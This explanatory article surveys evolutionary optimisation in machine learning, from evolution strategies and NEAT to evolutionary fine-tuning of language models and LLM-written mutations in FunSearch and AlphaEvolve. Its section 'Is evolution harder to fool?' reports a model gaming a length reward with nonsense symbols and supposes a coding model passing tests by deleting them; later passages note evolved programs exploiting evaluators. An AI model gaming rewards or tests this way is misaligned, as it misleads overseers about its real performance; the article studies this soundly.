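E stands for the average over all possible perturbations. To find the slope of *J*, write a child as *x* = θ + σε. The average counts each score *f*(*x*) in proportion to *p*(*x*), the probability density of drawing that child, which for a bell curve is proportional to exp(−(*x* − θ)²/2σ²). Moving θ changes which children are likely but does not change the score of any particular child. So only the slope of *p* matters, and that is *p*(*x*)(*x* − θ)/σ², or *p*(*x*)ε/σ. The slope of the average is therefore:

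∇*J*(θ) = (1/σ) E[*f*(θ + σε) ε]

With *N* children the algorithm can estimate this average, and it takes a step of size α in that direction:

θ ← θ + α × (1/*N*σ) × Σ *f*(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The formula adds up the perturbations, each multiplied by its score. The score doesn't have to be smooth. If it jumps from 0 to 1 once a weight passes some value, the slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent gets no guidance. But the children's average score climbs gradually as more of them land beyond the jump. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes this as blurring the original objective.

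They also test perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, which makes the estimate less noisy. For example, *f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 3)² peaks at *x* = 3. Starting from *x* = 0, perturbations of +1 and −1 produce children that score −4 and −16. Half the difference is 6, which matches the exact slope at *x* = 0, given by −2(*x* − 3). A step size of 0.1 then moves *x* to 0.6 and raises the score from −9 to −5.76.

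The two answers agree exactly because the curve bends by the same amount on both sides. The bend lowers each child's score by one point, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this effect. On a less regular curve, the estimate would be approximate.

### Why more weights mean more noise

If a network had only one weight, a random perturbation could only point towards the peak or away from it, but with a million weights, almost all of the perturbation points sideways. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect on an even slope. With *d* weights and *N* children, an average update moves a distance α in the right direction and about α√((*d* − 1)/*N*) sideways. The two distances are nearly equal with 100 weights and 100 children. With 7 billion weights and 30 children, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times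 larger than the movement in the right direction.

A sideways step does harm only if the score changes in that direction, so evolving a large network can be easier than that calculation suggests. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a simple model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. The difficulty depends on the number of directions that affect the score, which researchers call the intrinsic dimension.

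Another way to reduce wasted movement is to change the shape of the perturbations. Suppose the score rises along a narrow diagonal ridge. Round clouds of children mostly fall off its sides, while a cloud stretched along the ridge would not. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s, learns this shape as it goes. It keeps a table, *C*, that records how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. After each generation it moves the centre of the cloud towards the best children and blends their steps, *y*, into the table. In simplified form:

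*C* ← (1 − *c*)*C* + *c* Σ *wᵢ yᵢ yᵢ*ᵀ

Here *c* sets how fast the table changes, and better children get larger shares *w*. With two weights, *C* starts with 1 for each weight's variation and 0 for their tendency to move together. If the only successful step was 2 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and *c* is 0.2, the variations become 1.6 and 1.0, and the tendency to move together becomes 0.4. The next children will vary more in the first weight, and the two weights will tend to rise and fall together. A separate rule increases σ when successive moves point the same way and decreases it when they cancel out.

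CMA-ES is a standard choice for optimizing up to a few hundred numbers. But its table needs an entry for every pair of weights, or a million entries for 1,000 weights and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 7 billion. Evolutionary methods for large networks therefore have to use round clouds or other shapes much cruder than those CMA-ES can learn.

### Evolving the network's design

Early neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, mostly adjusted the weights of a layout that a person had chosen. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves the layout as well. Its networks start with inputs wired straight to outputs. A mutation can add a connection or split an existing connection by inserting a new unit.

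Recombining parents with different layouts is difficult because the fifth connection in one may do a different job from the fifth in the other. NEAT therefore gives each new connection a serial number, which its descendants inherit. Suppose one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a fitter one has 1, 2, 4 and 6. Their child takes its versions of 1 and 2 from either parent at random, and 4 and 6 from the fitter parent.

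Adding a unit to a network often lowers the network's score until evolution has adjusted the weights around the unit. NEAT protects these new structures by grouping similar networks into species, so that each network competes mainly within its own species. On a standard test, balancing two poles on a moving cart without information about their speeds, NEAT needed about a fifth as many trials as the best earlier method.

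NEAT's networks were tiny, and gradient descent was far better at setting the weights of large ones. Stanley later worked on novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new. Other researchers used evolution for the choices gradient descent couldn't make. In 2018 Google researchers evolved layouts for image recognition networks and used gradient descent to train each candidate's weights. The resulting network, AmoebaNet, slightly outperformed the best hand-designed networks on ImageNet, but every fitness score required training a network, and one search used 450 GPUs for about a week. Later architecture search methods needed much less computation because they shared weights between candidates or turned layout choices into adjustable numbers that gradient descent could handle.

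AutoML-Zero, from Google in 2020, also evolved the learning rule. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. All three started empty. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered instructions from a list of basic mathematical operations. At each step the algorithm drew a few candidates at random, added a mutated copy of the best one to the population, and discarded the oldest program.

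The programs first acquired a linear model, then gradient descent, and then a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. The best one scored 84.1% at telling apart pairs of image categories, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. So evolution could rediscover the main ideas of machine learning from very simple parts, although researchers chose those parts and the three-part structure. In 2023, a related search that started from an existing learning rule found Lion, which needs less memory than the usual rule for training large networks. Today researchers often have language models write the mutations.

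### From walking robots to language models

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied evolution strategies to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Training on many machines is usually slow because they must send each other a slope for every weight. With evolution strategies, machines that share the starting values of their random-number generators can reconstruct one another's random changes to the weights, so they need to exchange only one score per child. Using 1,440 processor cores, the researchers taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes.

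An evolutionary algorithm trained for an hour on Atari games outperformed the published one-day results of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and did worse on 28. It used 3 to 10 times as much game experience, but needed less computation for each moment of play, which partly offset the difference.

They also explain why evolution strategies suit tasks with delayed rewards. Many reinforcement learning methods add randomness to every action, so the noise in their estimates grows with the number of actions before the reward. An evolution strategy adds randomness once, to the weights, so its noise does not depend on the length of the episode. But the networks in this line of research had at most a few million weights, and most researchers assumed that evolution could not train networks with billions.

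Qiu, Gan and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). The team worked mainly at Cognizant AI Lab and included NEAT's co-inventor Miikkulainen. They used an evolution strategy for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. They perturbed every weight in models with 500 million to 8 billion weights, using only 30 children per generation, whereas earlier studies of far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

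Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. All methods used the same number of training evaluations.

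| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) | Evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
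| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Later comparisons found a much smaller advantage for evolution, or an advantage for GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and got 53.0% with evolution and 56.4% with GRPO. Their GRPO result was almost four times as high as Qiu and colleagues', which suggests that the original baseline was weak. GRPO also did better in six of their seven other comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution slightly ahead on a newer 4-billion-weight model, with 78.6% against 74.5%. Cognizant's own later overview, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), describes the method as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics, which is a fair reading of the evidence and a surprising result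 for a method that never computes a gradient.

### Is evolution harder to fool?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct one, not on whether the answer was right. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. With the evolution strategy, it earned similar rewards without such a penalty, and they saw no hacking in any run.

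They suggest this is because evolution improves the average score of many models with slightly different weights. A trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights fails in most of these models, so the average stays low. Reinforcement learning improves a single model, and because it samples word by word, it has many chances to happen on a symbol that exploits the reward.

The argument is plausible for fragile tricks, but it gives less reason to expect protection from sturdy ones. If a coding model learns to pass tests by deleting them, slightly perturbed copies would probably delete them too, and the whole cloud would score well. The evidence also comes from only one model, one simple reward and four runs at each setting. For now, the claim is worth testing further but is a poor reason to relax the checks on a reward.

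### How can thirty children steer seven billion weights?

Part of the answer is that fine-tuning is easier than the number of weights suggests. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that adjusting a model along a few directions, each of which changes many weights together, can work as well as adjusting every weight separately. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that initial training leaves a model surrounded by many useful variants, so a batch of random changes to its weights often includes a helpful one. It also cites a case in which researchers improved a model's mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters.

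Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 children per generation. Partway through, every child scored worse than its parent, generation after generation, yet the parent kept improving.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent scores 50, and any perturbation of the usual size lowers the score by 10 points because it disturbs abilities the model already has. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length, so every child loses about 10 points. Each child also gains or loses about a point depending on its direction, so the children score around 38 to 42. All are worse than the parent, but their ranking still shows which directions were better.

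The update averages the 30 perturbations, so most of their sideways movement cancels out. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the update is only about 9% as long as a single perturbation. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the damage is less than 0.1 points, while the movement in the right direction adds about 0.5, so the parent's score rises to about 50.4.

Smaller perturbations did produce some children that beat the parent, but the model learned more slowly because noise obscured the differences between the children. Following only the best child's direction, with the step scaled down, also worked less well than averaging. So at this scale an evolution strategy can make progress even when no child is fitter than the parent, and it resembles natural selection only loosely.

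How small the population can be depends on how the scores are processed. Most of these experiments standardise the scores by subtracting the generation's average and dividing by its spread. With two children, that turns any two different scores into +1 and −1, whether they were 50 and 51 or 0 and 100. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training with two children and right-or-wrong rewards collapsed with this step and recovered without it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the step helps with larger populations. It also found that larger models needed fewer children. Sixteen did almost as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not for one with 0.5 billion.

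### A million children on one GPU

Perturbing every weight separately is slow, because each child is in effect a different model and GPUs work best when many inputs pass through the same weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, EGGROLL, that solves much of this problem. A network stores most of its weights in rectangular tables. EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, and perturbs each weight by the product of its row and column numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 table then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The GPU can pass the inputs for all the children through the shared weights together, then add a correction for each child that takes little compute.

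Mathematicians call such a perturbation "rank one". A single one can change a table only in very restricted ways, but the sum of thousands can change it in any way. For models with billions of weights and large populations, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than with the ordinary method. It seems to lose little accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simplified model of the score, using rank-one perturbations on tables 4,096 wide adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance. Their improved version of EGGROLL did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons and significantly worse in none.

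This speed let Sarkar and colleagues train a small language model from scratch without gradients, using up to 1,048,576 children per generation on one GPU. The model calculated entirely in whole numbers, which makes ordinary gradient descent difficult. Its text-prediction error was 3.40 bits per character-sized unit, better than the 3.58 of a transformer with the same number of layers. But the transformer was a weak baseline because it learned by a plain form of gradient descent that suits that design poorly, and the evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The result shows that evolution can train unusual networks from scratch, but few developers would use that much computing to train a normal one.

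Fine-tuning is a better use. On RWKV, a kind of language model that needs little memory for each text it processes, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown while GRPO reached 23% in the same time on the same hardware. Training a 14-billion-weight version with EGGROLL on 32 GPUs for 12 hours raised its score on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, from 7% to 33%. GRPO would have needed more memory than was available. On transformers, which most developers use, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

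### What the model forgets

A fine-tuned model should keep the abilities it already had. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. The HellaSwag score stayed level when they trained with GRPO, but with evolution it fell by about 10% from its best value. The decline continued after Countdown accuracy stopped improving at around 200 updates. Evolution also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did.

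Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, each update is a random step, and the steps accumulate. For *d* weights, *T* updates, step size α and *N* children, the expected squared distance is:

distance² ≈ α²*dT*/*N*

They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, 30 children and α = 0.00075. The formula predicts that the weights will have moved a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so almost all the movement was drift. GRPO reached similar accuracy on the tasks, but its weights had moved only 1.84 by the end.

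Drift in directions that don't affect arithmetic puzzles may still affect other abilities. After the four tasks, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Two later papers dispute that forgetting is inherent in the method. Ba and colleagues found that weights drifted 41 to 44 times as far under evolution as under GRPO, yet the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. Undoing the smallest changes, which were the majority, barely affected what the models had learned. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier finding of forgetting to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in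 LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, report that lost performance often returns as training continues and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. Several of them work at the lab that introduced the method.

The studies agree that the weights drift, but differ mainly on how much damage this does. Longer training seems to increase the damage. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 updates per task instead of 100, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply. Stopping early helps, and so would a larger population, since by their formula four times as many children would halve the distance the weights drift. The Abdi, Hoy and Ba teams tested skills such as general knowledge, coding and common sense. Drift could also cause a model to lose its previously learned refusal to help with dangerous requests, so developers who use this method would need to test for that separately.

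### One good answer or many chances

Evolution also seems to preserve more of the variety in a model's answers, which can help when the model gets several tries at a problem. Suppose one model always solves problem A and never solves problem B, while another solves each half the time. Both average 50% on a single try. With ten tries per problem, the first model still solves only A, but the second has a 99.9% chance of solving each.

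Reinforcement learning tends to push models towards the first pattern. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with evolution on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school-level problems, the evolved models typically caught up at two tries and did better with more. With enough tries, some models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than they had before training.

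Ba and colleagues, at other institutions, saw the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics. With one try per problem, the model averaged 47.1% over six benchmarks after GRPO and 45.9% after evolution. With 32 tries, it averaged 77.0% after GRPO and 80.4% after evolution, compared with 78.6% before this training. These results favor GRPO for a chatbot that gives one answer. Evolution is more attractive when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works, as in searches for proofs or code.

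### When is evolution the better choice?

No search method is best for every problem. In their 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

To see why, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. One method tests A and then B, and another tests A and then C. Each finds a 1 unless both candidates it tests score 0, which happens in two of the eight assignments, so each succeeds in six. A cleverer rule for choosing the second test would do no better, because when all eight assignments count equally, A's score carries no information about the other two.

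Even given the theorem, evolution can outperform guessing on real problems, and comparing algorithms can be useful. Nearly all the possible assignments of scores to designs are patternless, but in real problems similar designs tend to have similar scores, and a method can exploit that. On OneMax with 100 bits, the simplest evolutionary algorithm needs at most about 1,410 tries on average, while random guessing would need about 10³⁰. The theorem implies that such an advantage comes from a match between the method and the problem, so anyone who claims that one algorithm is better than another should specify the problems.

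Evolutionary algorithms suit problems where the gradient is missing or of little use, such as training whole-number networks or optimising a score that compares two separate outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train models to judge their own knowledge, because the score compares a model's direct answer with its answer about whether it knows, and ordinary gradient training on single examples does not handle this comparison well. Evolutionary algorithms also suit tasks where rewards arrive only after a long series of actions, or where scores are noisy but improve with averaging. In all these cases, it helps if many candidates can run at the same time with little compute. Evolution strategies are also useful when memory is limited, because they only run the model and do not store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

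Gradient descent is still better for the initial training of a language model. Every word of text supplies a correction for every weight, so it is hard to justify using evolution, which needs 180 times the resources. Evolution is also a poor choice when each test is slow or expensive, as with physical robots. For fine-tuning, the two approaches now perform similarly enough that the choice between them can depend on memory, hardware and the need for varied answers.

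## What happens when language models write the mutations?

Random changes usually break a program and rarely improve one that still runs. Genetic programming avoids many crashes by swapping whole symbols instead of single characters. But replacing the multiplication sign in "total = price * quantity" with a minus sign still gives the wrong total.

Some improvements also need several edits at once. Renaming a variable that appears four times means changing all four places, and a program with only three changed may not run. If a random mutation had a 1 in 50 chance of getting each place right, it would get all four right about once in 6 million attempts.

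In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed having a language model write the mutations instead. Their model had 300 million weights and was trained on changes that programmers had saved on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each change came with a short message about its purpose, so the model learned which edits suit a given program and message.

They tested it on a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the two to a three, and measured how often a single mutation fixed every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 attempts. The language model sometimes fixed all five. Its success rate hardly changed as they misnamed more variables, but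 it dropped when they added the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

Lehman and colleagues then put the model inside an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best design in each of many categories. They started from one mediocre, hand-written program for a simulated walking robot, and the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones. The model's training data included no such robots. One disadvantage is that the model tends to make edits like those people already make, while random mutation can in principle reach any program.

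### FunSearch

Language models often write code that looks right but isn't. In FunSearch, Google DeepMind (2023) ran every program the model wrote and discarded those that failed or gave invalid answers. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines can wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest such set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest previously known set had 496.

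The researchers wrote most of the program. It gives every point a priority, goes through the points from highest to lowest, and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. This produces a valid set whatever the priorities are, so evolution only had to improve the function that assigns them. At first that function gave every point a priority of zero. In each prompt, the model received two earlier versions, with the better one last, and had to write the next. The evaluator counted the points in the set that the new version produced.

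FunSearch kept its population of programs varied by evolving several groups separately. Periodically, it emptied the worst half of the groups and restarted each with a good program from one of the surviving groups. Using about a million samples from the model, it found a set of 512 points.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. It can evolve files with hundreds of lines in any programming language, while FunSearch evolved one function of up to 10 or 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

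One example in the AlphaEvolve paper is a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The user supplies a working version, called the seed program, and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which here trains the network and measures its accuracy on test images.

Each cycle begins when AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration. It then prompts a Gemini model to improve the parent, including all the programs and their scores in the prompt. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%. The model outputs passages to find in the parent and text to replace them. Here the proposed changes increase the number of blocks of layers from three to six and add a penalty for large weights.

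AlphaEvolve applies these edits to make a child program and sends it to the evaluator. The user can set up tests of increasing difficulty, so that a child moves on to tests that need more computing only after doing well on those that need less. Evaluating a single child can use around 100 hours of computing.

The child then enters the database with its scores. If it classifies, say, 88% of images correctly, it is a strong candidate to be the next parent, but AlphaEvolve doesn't always choose the top scorer. Its database uses separate groups like FunSearch's and categories like those Lehman and colleagues used, so a weaker program with an unusual approach can also become a parent. The system doesn't need a separate recombination step, because the model can combine ideas from any of the programs in the prompt.

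### Results in 2025

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. For many problems, the researchers used it to evolve programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. Each search program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer found so far. The programs that did best early in the evolution made large gains from poor starting points, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

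The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers, which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the four-by-four case with 49. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's, they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger tables.

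Many of the other gains were small. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. It also lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924 on a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It sped up an important step in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Since Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's mutations, the system helped train one of its own components, but unlike some later agents, it did not rewrite itself. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, a change that tools used later in Google's design process found independently.

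### Results in 2026

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed a year of further uses. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, reported that Google made the system available to all its cloud customers on 9 July, after a private preview that began in December 2025. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, added results from more customers.

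| Use | Reported improvement | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | May |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A neural network finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | May |
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | One-tenth of the error of earlier optimised circuits | May |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less data written for each storage request | May |
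| Warehouse routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year | May |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice as fast, with better quality | May |
| Forecasting at Kinaxis | Over 22% better on key accuracy measures, with over 90% less running time | July |
| JetBrains programming software | 15–20% better performance | July |

These figures come from AlphaEvolve's developer and from customers whose results the developer chose to publish. They are good evidence that AlphaEvolve can improve software that experts have already worked on, but they do not show how often it succeeds, how much evolution contributes, or what skilled engineers could have achieved with the same time and computing power.

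### What do the edits change?

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outsiders mostly study open-source systems. OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's general design. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tries to use fewer samples, partly by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of these two systems and two others, GEPA and EvoX. GEPA guides its mutations with written lessons from earlier attempts, and EvoX adjusts its own search strategy. The runs covered 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Five language models wrote the mutations, and each run lasted 100 iterations.

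The researchers had another language model sort the edits into nine types. The most common was changing numerical settings. Edits that replaced a central part of the algorithm or made the code more efficient were less common but more likely to raise the score. Adding or removing an outside software library had the strongest link with improvement, but there were only 104 such edits, and the model and a human agreed poorly on which edits belonged to this type.

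In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to a program repeated lines that its lineage had deleted earlier. The share of repeats grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, a setting changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 within five iterations, disappeared again and came back a third time. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical, but their appendix shows that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so exact repeats make up less than 30%.

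Most branches were also dead ends. The winning program was typically only six edits from the seed in mathematics tasks and four in programming tasks. When the researchers reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each, they almost never got the same program. But the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score, so the gain depended more on the prompt and the model than on one lucky edit.

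They then asked how much of the gain in mathematics came from better numbers rather than better ideas. They took programs from the middle of a run and tuned a few constants in each (typically six) with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to choose the next settings. With only 24 trials per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs they tried. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program evolution had found by the end of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one case, evolution finished with a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

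Evolution had still produced the programs that the researchers tuned. The result suggests that evolution was useful for finding a structure early, and that a method that needs fewer resources could have done much of the later work. Fifteen comparisons are too few to show how widely this applies.

In the programming contests, the systems received scores on public tests, while the organisers kept other tests private. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 run-problem pairs on the private tests. They report that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, with the public score rising while the private one fell. By their own counts, however, three systems exceeded that level: EvoX with 3 of 8, OpenEvolve with 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve with 2 of 6. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public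 score.

### Two simpler methods

If so much of the search is wasted, a simpler procedure might do as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two such procedures. The first asks a language model to write a program from scratch up to 2,000 times and keeps the best one. The second asks for 20 programs, shows the model three that ran successfully, and asks for 20 more. It continues this way for ten generations, then starts again. It picks the three programs at random, so a program's score doesn't affect whether it has offspring.

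They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Fresh sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method with generations did so on six. Each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. The method with generations beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but fresh sampling did so in only two. OpenEvolve did poorly on the six mathematical problems it completed, but it used different models, so the comparison is less fair.

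ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have affected some of these results. But the study is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at the company that made it.

Rankings also depend on small details of the set-up. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The hints made both simple methods perform worse. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source rival, reports beating both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions, but comparisons between elaborate systems don't show whether the elaboration is necessary.

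### How much comes from evolution?

How the user poses the problem can matter more than the search method. One of the nine problems is to make a certain bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a formula with a few coefficients, and all three methods in the comparison found the same value. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow more coefficients and avoid rounding errors, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

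A poor evaluator can cancel out the benefits of search. Gideoni and colleagues also used several systems to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. Every automated design did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The systems had scored each design on only 90 answers, so they tended to pick designs that had scored well by luck. If 50 designs were equally good and each answer had an independent 40% chance of being right, luck alone would make the top scorer look about 12 percentage points better than it is.

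Good evaluators also take human work to build. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) says that researchers set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Some of that work goes into fixing flaws in the evaluator that evolved programs can exploit.

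The best evidence that evolution helps comes from AlphaEvolve's developers. When they turned evolution off and gave the model the same seed program every time, results were clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and touching spheres. Using only a small language model also gave worse results on matrix multiplication. The simple methods also fell furthest short on the spheres problem, reaching 438 spheres against AlphaEvolve's 593. However, ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolution, reached only 402, so AlphaEvolve's larger budget or expert guidance may explain much of the difference.

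No experiment has measured exactly how much each part contributes to the gain, and none could do so for every problem, because the parts depend on one another. The evaluator and the way the problem is formulated limit what any search can find. Within that limit, the model supplies most of the useful ideas, and building on earlier programs helps when a solution needs many steps. Elaborate rules for choosing parents have shown little benefit at budgets of tens of dollars. They may matter more in long, expensive searches, which outsiders have rarely tested.

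### Reading what evolved

An evolved program has one clear advantage over evolved weights, which is that people can read it. When an evolution strategy fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights, it changes all of them slightly, and no single change has a meaning that a reviewer could check. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines fits in seven lines of code. It gives each machine this score:

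score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would use half the free processor capacity of either of two machines. On the first it would use half the free memory, for a score of −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On the second it would use an eighth of the free memory, for a score of −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. The rule gives lower scores to placements that would use up one resource while leaving the other idle.

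An engineer can work this out by hand, and can also see that the formula would divide by zero for a job that needs no memory. The rule performed better than one from deep reinforcement learning, and Google preferred it partly because it was also easier to understand, debug and predict.

Readable code can lead to further discoveries too. While working on a problem related to cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of FunSearch's programs treated the coordinates in a highly symmetrical way. They used that symmetry to narrow the search and found larger constructions. The pattern would have been much harder to see in a bare list of points.

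This advantage shrinks as programs grow. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding matrix multiplication methods took 15 mutations, and the list of changes runs to nearly 200 lines. The program adds random noise in several places, and one term randomly replaces values in the calculation. According to the model's comments in the code, this encourages exploration, but a reviewer would have to remove each part and rerun the program to learn what that part does. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program typically grew by a third in length, while its number of numerical constants grew by 70%. A person reading a constant such as 0.99992 may not learn why it works better than 0.99988.

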